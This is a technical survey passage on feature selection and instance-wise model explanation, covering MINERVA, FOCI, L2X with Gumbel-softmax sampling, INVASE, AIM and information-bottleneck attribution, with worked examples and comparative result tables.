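The first test used the equality example with 30 features and 50,000 samples, in which features 3 and 8 determined the outcome. MINERVA and FOCI (Feature Ordering by Conditional Independence) selected exactly these two. FOCI measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the outcome's remaining variation a candidate explains once other features are known. The other five methods, including KSG, kept all 30 features. The test used KSG to score features one at a time, so its failure is weak evidence about nearest-neighbour estimates for pairs.

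FOCI's success is surprising because it adds features one at a time and no single feature has an advantage at the first step. The paper reports only one selection per method, so the success may be partly due to chance.

The second test had 40 features, again with 50,000 samples. When two discrete features were equal, the outcome was a weighted sum of sines of some continuous features, and otherwise it was a weighted sum of cosines of others. The two discrete features are control-flow features, like $c$ in the three-bit example. Ten features were relevant, and each method had to select ten. A gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, then predicted the outcome from each selection:

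| Selection | Relevant features found | Out-of-sample $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 features | 10 | 0.799 |
| MINERVA | 10 | 0.847 |
| Boruta | 8 | 0.702 |
| HSIC Lasso | 8 | 0.700 |
| KSG, one feature at a time | 7 | 0.698 |
| Recursive feature elimination | 5 | 0.626 |
| Random forest importance | 5 | 0.621 |
| FOCI | 3 | 0.586 |

Boruta compares each feature's importance with that of shuffled copies, and HSIC Lasso uses a kernel measure of dependence. Both methods found all eight continuous features but missed the two discrete ones. As a result, the boosting model's $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance it explains, was about 0.15 lower with their features than with MINERVA's. MINERVA's features also gave a higher $R^2$ than the full set, presumably because the model no longer had 30 irrelevant features to overfit.

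These results show that a critic can find control-flow features where common methods fail. But the test's designers chose a kind of dependence that suits their method, and it is unclear how often real data have this kind of dependence.

The third test used 3 million card transactions with 214 features, of which 0.1% were fraudulent. Selecting features did not improve the score, which was the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of how well a model finds fraud without raising false alarms. The score was 0.750 with all the features, 0.746 with the 160 that MINERVA kept at a regularisation coefficient of 1,000, and 0.736 with the 90 it kept at 10,000. KSG kept 197 features and also scored 0.750, while Boruta kept 36 and scored 0.685. A company that wants to collect fewer features might accept a score 0.014 lower in exchange for dropping more than half of them.

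The information about a binary outcome can't exceed 0.693 nats, while a coefficient of 1,000 on the sparsity penalty adds at least 1,000 to the loss. The loss would therefore be lowest with nearly all the weight on one feature. The method probably kept 160 features more because of the stopping point and the threshold than because it balanced information against sparsity.

### Selecting features with a predictor

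In *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2016) score sets of features by the conditional-likelihood bound. Their method needs no shuffled pairs or neural network. At each step, a forward search adds the feature that raises the bound the most.

The predictor behind the bound comes from Bayes' rule and a simple model of the features within each class. The naive version assumes that the features are independent once the class is known. The pairwise version predicts each new feature from every selected feature separately, given the class, and takes the geometric mean of the resulting probabilities. Both need estimates for at most two features at a time, and both take about as long to run as mRMR. In the three-bit example they give these bounds:

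| Features | True information (nats) | Naive bound | Pairwise bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.184 |
| $a$, $c$ | 0.184 | 0.082 | 0.184 |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0.368 | 0.178 | 0.331 |

The naive version assigns no value to $c$, because $c$ alone is independent of the outcome. The pairwise version is exact for any two features and recovers 90% of the information in all three.

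Adding a feature can lower the bound, although it can't lower the true information. Adding a copy of $a$ to $a$ makes the naive predictor count the same evidence twice and become overconfident, which lowers its bound from 0.082 to 0.016 nats. The method therefore penalises redundancy without a separate term for it. When no candidate raises the bound, the search keeps the features it has selected and starts a new round with only the remaining ones, scoring them from zero.

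Gao and colleagues prove that when the data follow a tree with the outcome at its root, the search first selects features that depend directly on the outcome, until the selected features carry all the available information. In a simulated tree, the naive version chose the three direct features, although two of them carried only 0.052 and 0.022 nats individually. A ranking by individual information would have replaced those two with indirect features that carried 0.058 nats each but added no new information.

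They also object to the two independence assumptions behind the pairwise scores. They argue that the selected features can be independent both given the candidate, and given the candidate and the outcome, only in a special case in which the search would have selected the candidate first. The three-bit example is an exception, because both assumptions hold for the candidate $c$ after $a$ and $b$ are selected, yet $c$ alone carries no information about the outcome. The assumptions conflict in many ordinary datasets, but not as generally as they argue.

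Gao and colleagues averaged the error rate over selections of 10 to 100 features on each of 17 real and artificial datasets. The naive version was significantly better than JMI on ten datasets, tied on six and worse on one. Against mRMR it had 11 wins, four ties and two losses. The pairwise version had nine wins, six ties and two losses against JMI, and the same record against mRMR. It had the lowest error on GISETTE, 4.2% compared with 5.9% for JMI. JMI was slightly better on MADELON, where features matter jointly, at 15.3% compared with 16.6%.

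The naive version had lower error than the pairwise one on several small biomedical datasets, for example 7.4% against 14.5% on lung cancer data. It makes a cruder assumption but requires estimating fewer probabilities. The same trade-off made simple scores beat the full conditional score on GISETTE.

Neither version solves the equality problem that MINERVA was designed to solve. The naive bound for the matching pair is zero. The pairwise bound is the full 0.562 nats, but a forward search calculates it only after selecting one of the two features. At the first step, nothing distinguishes these two features from the other 28.

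## Learning to Explain: choosing features for each prediction

*Learning to Explain* (Chen et al.) introduced L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together to maximise the conditional-likelihood bound. After training, the selector can explain a new input in one pass. L2X needs the model's output probabilities but no access to its internals, so it can explain a neural network, a set of decision trees or a remote service that returns only these probabilities.

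### From a model to an explanation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect inputs of the kind the model will face, and query the model for its output probabilities on each one.
2. Choose $k$, and decide what counts as one feature, such as a word or a patch of an image.
3. Train the selector and the predictor together. For each input, the selector gives every feature a weight, a random draw based on the weights picks up to $k$ features, and the predictor receives the input with all other features set to zero. Both networks then change slightly in the direction that makes the predictor's output closer to the model's.
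4. To explain a new input, run the selector once and keep the $k$ features with the largest weights. This step uses neither the random draw nor the predictor.

The objective behind these steps is

$$\max_{\mathcal E}\; I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{with } S\sim\mathcal E(X),\; |S|=k.$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output and $\mathcal E$ is the explainer, a rule that assigns each input either a subset of features or a probability for every subset. Chen and colleagues state a theorem about the best such rule. For each input $x$, it picks

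$$\mathcal E^*(x)=\arg\min_S\;\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{1}{p(Y\mid x_S)}\;\Big|\;x\right].$$

The expectation uses the model's output probabilities for the full input, and $p(Y\mid x_S)$ is the model's average prediction over all inputs that share the values $x_S$. The theorem also includes the converse, that any optimal explainer picks such a subset for almost every input.

We can interpret the formula in terms of codes. An efficient code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$. If someone designs a code for the model's output knowing only $x_S$, the best subset makes the messages shortest on average.

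Suppose a model has learned the three-bit rule exactly. For the input $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=1$, it gives $y=1$ a probability of 0.9. A code based on $a$ and $c$ uses the same probability and needs 0.469 bits on average. A code based on $a$ and $b$, or on $b$ and $c$, uses 50:50 odds because the two bits disagree, and needs 1 bit. The pair $a$ and $c$ gives the shortest code, so it is the best choice under the theorem. If $b$ were 1, $a$ and $b$ would give an equally short code, so either pair could be chosen.

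The proof starts from the fact that, for a given input, no random mixture of subsets can have a shorter average code than the best single subset. This remains true after averaging over inputs. Adding the entropy of $Y$ then turns the averages into mutual information, but this step is flawed because it leaves out what the choice of subset can itself reveal about the input.

Solving the problem directly would require $p(y\mid x_S)$ for every subset. A review of 400 words has about $2.6\times10^{19}$ subsets of ten. L2X replaces the unknown probabilities with the predictor's, which gives the conditional-likelihood bound. In principle each subset needs its own predictor, but L2X uses a single network $g$ for all of them and indicates the subset by zeroing the rest of the input:

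$$(\tilde x_S)_i=\begin{cases}x_i & \text{if } i\in S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a model with several classes, training maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid X)\,\log g(y\mid \tilde X_S)\Big].$$

The sum weights each class by the model's own probability, which is less noisy than drawing a label. If the predictor gives the correct 90:10 odds in the example, the sum is always −0.325 nats. Drawing a label would instead give −0.105 nats 90% of the time and −2.303 nats the other 10%.

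### Drawing a subset with Gumbel noise

The selector can't learn by gradient descent if it simply keeps the $k$ largest weights. A small change in a weight usually leaves the subset unchanged, so the gradient is zero. When a weight enters or leaves the top $k$, the subset changes abruptly and the gradient is undefined. L2X avoids this problem with a technique that two 2016 papers introduced independently, *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh) and *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole).

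Start with the choice of a single feature, where the selector gives feature $i$ the probability $p_i$. Draw a uniform random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each feature and convert it to Gumbel noise:

$$G_i=-\log(-\log u_i).$$

Choosing the feature with the largest $\log p_i+G_i$ selects feature $i$ with probability exactly $p_i$. All the randomness is now in the noise, which does not depend on the selector. The remaining obstacle is the choice of the largest value, and a softmax can replace it:

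$$C_i=\frac{\exp\{(\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_j\exp\{(\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\}}.$$

The values $C_i$ are positive and add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly they are spread. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one feature, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, the result becomes an ordinary random choice of one feature. Maddison and colleagues show that $C_i$ is the largest value with probability $p_i$ at every temperature.

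To choose several features, Chen and colleagues make $k$ independent draws at a temperature of 0.1 and take the largest value for each feature:

$$V_i=\max_{j=1,\dots,k} C_i^{\,j}.$$

During training, the predictor receives each feature multiplied by its $V_i$ instead of an input with exact zeros.

The table shows one case with $k=2$. The selector assigns probability 0.45 to $a$, 0.10 to $b$ and 0.45 to $c$. The uniform random numbers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 in draw 1, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 in draw 2.

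| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | −0.799 | −2.303 | −0.799 |
| Draw 1: Gumbel noise | 0.672 | −0.186 | 0.367 |
| Draw 1: sum | −0.127 | −2.488 | −0.432 |
| Draw 1: softmax at 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Draw 2: Gumbel noise | −0.476 | 1.031 | 0.087 |
| Draw 2: sum | −1.274 | −1.272 | −0.711 |
| Draw 2: softmax at 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.993 |
| Larger of the two, $V$ | 0.955 | 0.004 | 0.993 |

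If we code the bits as −1 and 1, the input $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=1$ becomes (1, −1, 1), and the predictor receives (0.955, −0.004, 0.993). This is close to (1, 0, 1), the coded input with its second entry set to zero, but every entry changes smoothly with the selector's weights.

The slope of $C_i$ with respect to $\log p_i$ is $C_i(1-C_i)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The slope is 0.43 for $a$ in draw 1 and only 0.07 for $c$ in draw 2, and it can reach 2.5 when two features nearly tie. At a low temperature, most draws therefore contribute very little to the selector's gradient and a few contribute a lot, which makes the gradient noisy.

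At a temperature of 1 the slope never exceeds 0.25, but the same noise would give $V$ = (0.546, 0.267, 0.467). The predictor would receive about half of $a$ and $c$ and a quarter of $b$, unlike the explanations the selector will eventually produce. Jang and colleagues recommend starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training, whereas Chen and colleagues keep it at 0.1 throughout. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a close variant of the method, where small temperatures give low bias but high variance.

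REINFORCE, an older alternative, avoids the softmax by drawing an exact subset and multiplying the gradient of that subset's log probability by the value of the objective. This gradient is correct on average, but Chen and colleagues chose the Gumbel approach because its gradients vary less.

### When two draws pick the same feature

Independent draws can favour the same feature, which leaves fewer than $k$ distinct features. In the example, this happens 41.5% of the time, and the two draws favour $a$ and $c$ only 40.5% of the time. The problem grows with $k$. If the selector puts all its weight equally on ten words, ten draws cover 6.5 of them on average and all ten about once in 2,800 attempts. The predictor therefore trains on fewer features than the final explanation contains.

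Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, remove the duplicates by drawing without replacement. They add Gumbel noise to each log probability once and choose the features with the $k$ largest sums. In the example, this raises the probability of choosing $a$ and $c$ to 73.6%. To keep the gradient usable, they replace the choice of the $k$ largest with a series of $k$ softmaxes, each of which lowers the scores of features that earlier softmaxes weighted heavily.

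With this change and the same networks as L2X, ten selected words preserved the model's verdict on 91.7% of film reviews, up from 90.7%. The 95% intervals are about ±0.4 percentage points, so the gain is small but probably real. With one selected sentence per review, the share rose from 82.9% to 83.2%, which is within the margin of error. This makes sense because a single draw can't produce duplicates.

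In another example from Xie and Ermon, L2X could have kept all six words of the review "read the book forget the movie" but left some out, and the model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. They suggest that selecting the same word more than once caused this. Ranking words by weight can't select a word twice, so any effect of duplicates must come from the weights the selector learned in training.

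### Tests on artificial data

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial datasets with ten features each, where they knew which features mattered:

- In the XOR data, the outcome depends on the product $x_1x_2$, so neither feature is informative alone.
- In the "orange skin" data, it depends on $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2-4$, so the examples with a positive label lie mostly outside a four-dimensional sphere.
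- In the additive data, it depends on $-100\sin(2x_1)+2|x_2|+x_3+e^{-x_4}$.
- In the switch data, $x_1$ comes from one of two Gaussians centred at −3 and 3. Depending on which one it is, the outcome follows either the orange-skin rule or the additive rule, each with its own four features.

For each dataset they trained a neural network and explained its predictions with L2X and five other methods:

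| Method | How it scores features | What it needs from the model | Work per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fits a sparse linear model to the outputs at random points near the input | Outputs | Thousands of queries |
| Kernel SHAP | Estimates Shapley values by sampling | Outputs | Thousands of queries |
| DeepLIFT | Traces the difference from a reference output back through the network | Internal structure | One backward pass |
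| Saliency | Takes the size of the output's gradient | Gradients | One backward pass |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the gradient by the feature's value | Gradients | One backward pass |
| L2X | Uses the trained selector's weights | Outputs, for training only | One forward pass |

The first five methods approximate the model near an input by adding up a separate contribution from each feature. L2X does not require contributions to be additive, which could help when features matter only in combination.

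L2X performed best on the additive and switch data and tied for best with DeepLIFT and SHAP on the XOR data. On the orange-skin data, all the methods were close to perfect, and L2X and LIME were the most consistent.

The experiments measured the median rank of the truly relevant features, which is a lenient test. With five relevant features, the best possible median is 3, and a method achieves it even if it ranks four of them at the top and the fifth last. We therefore can't tell from the switch test whether L2X found the switch itself. The additive formula is also odd as printed. Its sine term ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three terms together rarely exceed 10, so $x_1$ would almost decide the outcome by itself.

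In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) ran a similar but stricter test and got very different results. They used 11 features and rescaled the additive formula so that all four of its features matter. In their three switch datasets, the sign of $x_{11}$ determines which of two rules applies. They trained on 10,000 examples and measured the share of relevant features that each method selected. The chance column shows the expected result of choosing $k$ features at random.

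| Rule behind the outcome | $k$ | Chance | L2X | LIME | SHAP | Hide&Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 2 | 18% | 30% | 19% | 64% | 100% |
| Sum of four squares | 4 | 36% | 75% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Additive | 4 | 36% | 43% | 96% | 92% | 99% |
| Switch: product or squares | 5 | 45% | 44% | 54% | 72% | 99% |
| Switch: product or additive | 5 | 45% | 53% | 50% | 74% | 97% |
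| Switch: squares or additive | 5 | 45% | 53% | 51% | 72% | 98% |

L2X was close to chance on four of the six datasets and behind SHAP on all of them. Ellinson and colleagues introduced Hide&Seek themselves, so its scores deserve the usual caution about a new method, but they had no obvious reason to favour SHAP over L2X. L2X was among the best methods on the XOR data in 2018, and the product dataset uses the same rule, so the difference probably comes from how the two groups trained L2X.

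### Tests on film reviews and handwritten digits

For real data nobody knows the truly relevant features, so Chen and colleagues introduced a measure called post-hoc accuracy. They set the unselected features to zero, give the result to the original model, and check whether its most likely class is the same as for the full input. Over $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{post-hoc accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_y p\big(y\mid \tilde x_S^{(n)}\big)=\arg\max_y p\big(y\mid x^{(n)}\big)\Big].$$

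The bracket equals 1 when the classes agree and 0 otherwise. The measure does not use the recorded label, so an explanation of a wrong prediction scores well if it leads the model to the same wrong answer. Later work has questioned the measure, partly because it uses the original model, which was not trained on masked inputs.

Learning to Explain also reports human accuracy. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw only the selected words of a review and judged whether it was positive or negative. Human accuracy is the share of 500 reviews for which their combined judgement matched the model's prediction. This measure relies on the selected words expressing an attitude to the film.

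The review tests used 50,000 IMDB film reviews, half for training and half for testing. The average review has 231 words in 10.7 sentences. One of the two models was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words. The other was a hierarchical LSTM, which processes the words of each sentence in order and then the sentences. Both classified about 90% of the test reviews correctly. A third test used a convolutional network that classified images of handwritten 3s and 8s with 99.7% accuracy. L2X selected four of the 49 square patches in each image.

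| Model | Explanation | Post-hoc accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, reviews | 10 words | over 90% | 84.4% |
| Hierarchical LSTM, reviews | 1 sentence | 84.9% (84.4% in the text) | 77.4% |
| Convolutional network, digits | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not measured |

Ten words are about 4% of an average review, and four patches are about 8% of an image. The ten separate words preserved the model's prediction more often than a single sentence did, even though an average sentence has about 22 words. The comparison isn't exact, because the word and sentence explanations were of different models.

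Chen and colleagues point out that people agreed with the model slightly more often after reading ten words than after reading the whole review, where earlier work found 83.3% agreement. With 500 reviews, however, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. The result still suggests that a reader can predict how the model will classify a review about as well from ten well-chosen words as from the full text.

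Learning to Explain reports no results on the reviews or the digits for other explanation methods or for randomly selected words or patches. With two classes of similar size, guessing would agree with the model about half the time. The results show that short explanations can preserve most of the model's predictions, but they don't show how much of this agreement is due to L2X.

### Choosing $k$, the features and the mask

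Chen and colleagues let the user choose $k$, though they say it can also be tuned. A larger $k$ preserves more of the model's output but makes the explanation longer. The bigger limitation is that $k$ must be the same for every input. In two of the switch datasets above, some inputs have three relevant features and others have five. With $k=5$, at least two selected features are irrelevant whenever only three matter. This problem doesn't arise in the 2018 switch data, because every input has five relevant features.

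Hide&Seek and two earlier methods, INVASE and REAL-x, let the number of selected features vary. They penalize each selected feature and keep the features whose selection weight is above 0.5. The user has to choose the size of the penalty, which is harder to interpret than a number of features.

The user also decides what counts as a feature. For the digits, Chen and colleagues used patches because patches are easier to look at than scattered pixels. Grouping pixels also reduces the search from about 15.6 billion ways to choose four of 784 pixels to 211,876 ways to choose four of 49 patches. For text, they represented each word by a list of numbers and multiplied the whole list by the same mask value, so that each word is either visible or hidden as a whole.

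A selector can also favour groups of words without fixing the groups in advance. *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) describes a way of sampling words in which selecting one can make its neighbours more likely to be selected. On beer reviews, this method selected runs of adjacent words, while simpler sampling methods selected scattered ones. Its selected words were also more often in the sentences that annotators had marked as relevant.

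Setting hidden features to zero is convenient but can be ambiguous. If a feature is coded as 0 or 1, a hidden 1 looks the same as a visible 0. Coding it as −1 or 1 avoids this. For a continuous feature, an exact zero almost never occurs naturally, so in principle the predictor can distinguish a hidden value from a visible one.

Images of digits are more difficult because the black background normally has the value 0, so the predictor receives the same input whether an empty patch is selected or hidden. Ellinson and colleagues note that arcs on the left indicate an 8, while their absence indicates a 3. L2X can show the predictor an arc, but it has no direct way to show that a patch is empty.

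Hide&Seek replaces hidden features with random values taken from other examples, one feature at a time. These are harder for the predictor to recognise than zeros. If the predictor can recognise hidden features, a selector and predictor that train together can use their pattern as a signal, which is the main problem in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). When features are correlated, however, random values can produce combinations that never occur in real data. Sampling the hidden features from their distribution given the visible ones would be ideal, but this distribution is difficult to model.

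### The cost and reliability of training

L2X does most of its computation in advance, when it trains a selector to choose features for each input. LIME and Kernel SHAP need no training, but they query the model thousands of times for each explanation, or tens of millions of times for 10,000 inputs. Chen and colleagues found L2X much faster than both for that many inputs, even including its training time. Training a selector would be wasteful for a handful of explanations, but it is worthwhile when a bank or hospital has to explain every decision a model makes. A substantial change to the model would mean training the selector again.

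L2X is also fast compared with similar methods. Ellinson and colleagues measured the total time to train on 10,000 examples and explain another 10,000. L2X took 3 seconds, Hide&Seek 5 seconds, REAL-x 76 seconds and INVASE 79 minutes.

Several groups have tried to improve the learning by changing how the selector draws subsets. In *SIMPLE*, Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022) show the predictor exactly $k$ features in full and hide the rest. For the gradient, they use each feature's exact probability of being in the subset. Listing all the subsets would take too long, so they go through the features one at a time and update the probability of having selected $0, 1, 2, \ldots, k$ so far. The number of steps is proportional to the number of features times $k$.

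On a problem with only 252 possible subsets, where the exact gradient could be calculated, REINFORCE's estimates had no bias but high variance. Xie and Ermon's method had some bias and some variance. SIMPLE had less variance than REINFORCE, and less bias and variance than Xie and Ermon's method.

*Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling* (Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour, 2024) returns to the REINFORCE approach and reduces the variance of its gradient estimates. The estimates are correct on average, and the predictor doesn't have to be differentiable, so it could be a set of decision trees. In feature selection experiments, the method was competitive with existing ones.

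Two of these papers tested L2X on the same beer reviews, where the task is to predict a rating for aroma from $k$ words. Precision is the share of selected words that lie in sentences annotators marked as being about aroma. The errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 100.

| Way of drawing words | Tested by | Error, $k=5$ | Error, $k=10$ | Error, $k=15$ | Precision, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
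| L2X | *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 44% |
| L2X | Ahmed and colleagues | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 27% |
| Without replacement | *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 50% |
| Without replacement | Ahmed and colleagues | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 44% |
| Neighbouring words linked | *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 60% |
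| SIMPLE | Ahmed and colleagues | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 47% |

The two papers roughly agree about drawing without replacement but not about L2X, whose error is two to three times as large in one as in the other. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, its error also rises with $k$. Extra words can't reduce the available information, so the training must have gone wrong. Ahmed and colleagues used the standard settings from the L2X paper and tried four temperatures, while the earlier paper searched a wider range of settings. With careful tuning, L2X comes close to the newer methods in error, and most of the remaining difference is in which words it selects.

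Salesforce similarly warns in its tutorial *L2X (learning to explain) for text classification* that the explanations are fast, but their quality depends heavily on the explanation network's structure and training settings.

L2X also has difficulty with small datasets. Ellinson and colleagues applied six methods to gene-expression data from 572 breast cancer samples, with 100 genes and four tumour types. Hide&Seek, INVASE, REAL-x and SHAP all ranked ESR1 and CCNB2, which have known links to breast cancer, as the top two genes. Neither was among L2X's top ten. L2X selected its top ten at nearly equal rates, between 58% and 64% of the time, which suggests that it had not learned to distinguish the important genes from the rest.

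## Other ways to turn information into an explanation

L2X shows a fixed number of features, gives one explanation per prediction, hides the remaining features completely, and chooses features by mutual information. Other methods let the number of features vary, score every class, add noise instead of hiding features, or compare predictions with and without each feature. A few try to select features by causal influence.

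### Subsets of varying size

Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of features vary from one input to the next. Their objective charges for each selected feature instead of fixing $k$:

$$\min\;\mathbb E\Big[D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_S)\big)+\rho\,|S|\Big].$$

The divergence compares the prediction from the full input with the prediction from the selected features, and $\rho$ is the penalty per feature. If the subset is the same for every input, the average divergence is the information lost by discarding the other features, as in Koller and Sahami's criterion. Minimising it is then the same as maximising L2X's $I(X_S;Y)$, so the main difference between the two objectives is the penalty.

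INVASE trains three networks:

1. The selector gives each feature a probability, and a separate random draw for each feature decides whether to keep it. Unlike L2X's draws, these can't pick the same feature twice.
2. The predictor estimates the outcome from the kept features, and a baseline network estimates it from all the features.
3. The predictor and the baseline learn from their own errors. The selector learns to repeat draws that kept few features and still gave the predictor a low loss compared with the baseline's.

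The baseline removes noise that the selector can't influence. Suppose both networks have learned the three-bit rule, and a draw keeps $c$ and the bit it points to. Both give $y$ the correct 90:10 odds, so each has a loss of 0.105 nats nine times in ten and 2.303 nats otherwise, and the difference between their losses is always zero. If the draw keeps nothing, the predictor's loss is 0.693 nats, and the difference is 0.588 or −1.609. The difference then averages 0.368 nats, which is the divergence in the objective, but it is noisy. The baseline therefore helps most once the selector has found good subsets.

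In the same example, showing $c$ and the relevant bit loses no information but adds a penalty of $2\rho$. Showing nothing loses 0.368 nats, so the two-bit explanation is better only if $\rho$ is below 0.184 nats. This assumes that the choice of features gives the predictor no information, which INVASE does not guarantee.

Yoon and colleagues report that INVASE significantly outperformed existing methods on artificial and real data. *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (Tan, 2025) later compared it with L2X on images of handwritten 3s and 8s. When each method selected four of an image's 49 patches, those patches preserved the classifier's prediction for 94.5% of images with INVASE and 94.0% with L2X. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 percentage points, so the methods performed about equally well. However, the test gave both methods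 the same number of patches, which removed INVASE's main advantage. INVASE was much slower than L2X in the tests by Ellinson and colleagues.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Gur and Eliav, 2025) trains a model to explain its own predictions with small sufficient reasons, which are subsets of features that fix the predicted class. It defines three versions of a sufficient reason, in which the class must stay the same when the other features take fixed reference values, random values, or any values within some range. In the three-bit example with $a=b=c=1$, the bits $a$ and $c$ fix the class whatever $b$ is. Fixing only $a$ preserves the class for 75% of the possible combinations of $b$ and $c$, which may be enough for the random version.

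One method trains a network to output a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The network then runs again with the other features replaced, and training penalises wrong predictions, changes of class between the two runs, and large explanations. On image and language tasks, the explanations were concise and faithful, and took much less time to produce than those from methods that search after training. Predictive performance stayed about the same.

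This approach requires training a new model or further training an existing one, so it can't explain a model that must stay unchanged. But searching for a sufficient reason after training is hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a common type of neural network, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even with fixed reference values, and finding one close to the smallest size is also intractable in the worst case.

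### A score for every class

A single subset of features doesn't show which class each feature supports. A doctor might want to know which findings point to pneumonia and which to heart failure, even if the model predicts pneumonia. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) trains an explainer, AIM, that outputs a table $W_x$ with a weight for every feature and class.

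AIM builds on LIME, which fits a separate linear model around each input. For each training input, a selector gives every feature a probability of staying visible, and random draws produce a masked version. The original model classifies this version. AIM adds up the visible features' weights for each class, converts the sums to probabilities, and compares them with the model's answer. A third network tries to predict the model's answer to the full input from the masked version. The total loss is

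$$\mathcal L_1+\alpha\,\mathcal L_2+\beta\,\mathbb E\,\|W_x\|_{2,1},$$

where $\mathcal L_1$ is the error of the weights, $\mathcal L_2$ is the error of the third network, and the last term favours sparse weights. Minimising $\mathcal L_2$ maximises a conditional-likelihood bound, as in L2X. But here the bound only teaches the selector which masked versions are worth learning from, and the explanation comes from the weights.

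This guidance matters because a 50-word text has about $10^{15}$ possible masks, and only a tiny fraction of them approximately preserve the original prediction. Vo and colleagues report that learned masks gave significantly better explanations than masks drawn by a fixed rule. After training, the user can choose how many features to show by taking those with the largest weights for the class of interest.

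AIM has to query the model again for every masked input during training, whereas L2X can collect all the model's outputs in advance. AIM also uses only the model's most likely class for each mask. In the three-bit example, revealing $c$ in addition to $a$ can raise the probability of the right answer from 70% to 90% without changing the most likely class, so $\mathcal L_1$ does not distinguish between the two outputs.

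### Noise instead of removal

An explainer can also weaken a feature gradually. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add noise to an internal layer of an image classifier and look for the most noise the classifier can tolerate without changing its verdict. If $R$ is the layer's activations, the following layers receive

$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the activations. Each activation has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at 0 noise replaces it completely.

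The method is an information bottleneck, which tries to keep as little information about the input as possible while preserving what is relevant to the outcome. It minimises

$$\mathcal L_{CE}+\beta\,\mathcal L_I,$$

where $\mathcal L_{CE}$ is the classifier's loss for the target class and $\mathcal L_I$ measures the information that gets through. The exact amount, $I(R;Z)$, depends on the distribution of $Z$ over all images, which is unknown. Schulz and colleagues replace that distribution with a normal distribution $Q$ that has the activations' mean and variance and treats them as independent:

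$$I(R;Z)=\mathbb E\big[D(P(Z\mid R)\,\|\,Q)\big]-D(P(Z)\,\|\,Q)\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[D(P(Z\mid R)\,\|\,Q)\big]=\mathcal L_I.$$

This is the same kind of upper bound that Poole and colleagues describe. For a single activation $r$, the divergence has a simple formula:

$$-\log(1-\lambda)+\tfrac12\left[(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2\,\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}-1\right].$$

It is zero at $\lambda=0$. For an activation one standard deviation above the mean, it is 0.64 bits at $\lambda=0.5$ and 3.19 bits at $\lambda=0.9$, and it grows without limit as the noise disappears.

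To explain an image, the method starts with almost no noise, at $\lambda\approx0.993$. It makes ten copies of the image with different noise and adjusts $\lambda$ in ten gradient steps, which takes 100 runs of the classifier. It then adds up the bits at each position in the layer and stretches the resulting map to the size of the image. A faster version trains a second network to predict $\lambda$ in one pass.

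A score of zero means that noise can replace the region without changing the classifier's prediction. But Schulz and colleagues note that the classifier might still use that region when there is no noise. Suppose it can recognise a train from either the locomotive or the tracks. The method can discard the locomotive as long as the tracks remain, so the locomotive can get a low score even if the classifier used it in the original image.

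One test used 11,849 photos in which a box marked the object. For a box of $n$ pixels, the score was the share of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it. On the classifier ResNet-50, the image-by-image version scored 0.620, compared with 0.484 for the faster version, 0.468 for the best existing method and 0.167 for random pixel scores. So the maps find the object, but a correct map of a classifier that relies on the background would score badly.

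When Schulz and colleagues removed image tiles in order of importance, their method's lead over the best alternative was much smaller. It scored 0.572 against 0.565 with small tiles and was slightly behind with larger ones. They had also tuned their own method on this test. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) warn that learned masks can trigger artefacts of the model, and that the smoothing these masks need hides fine detail.

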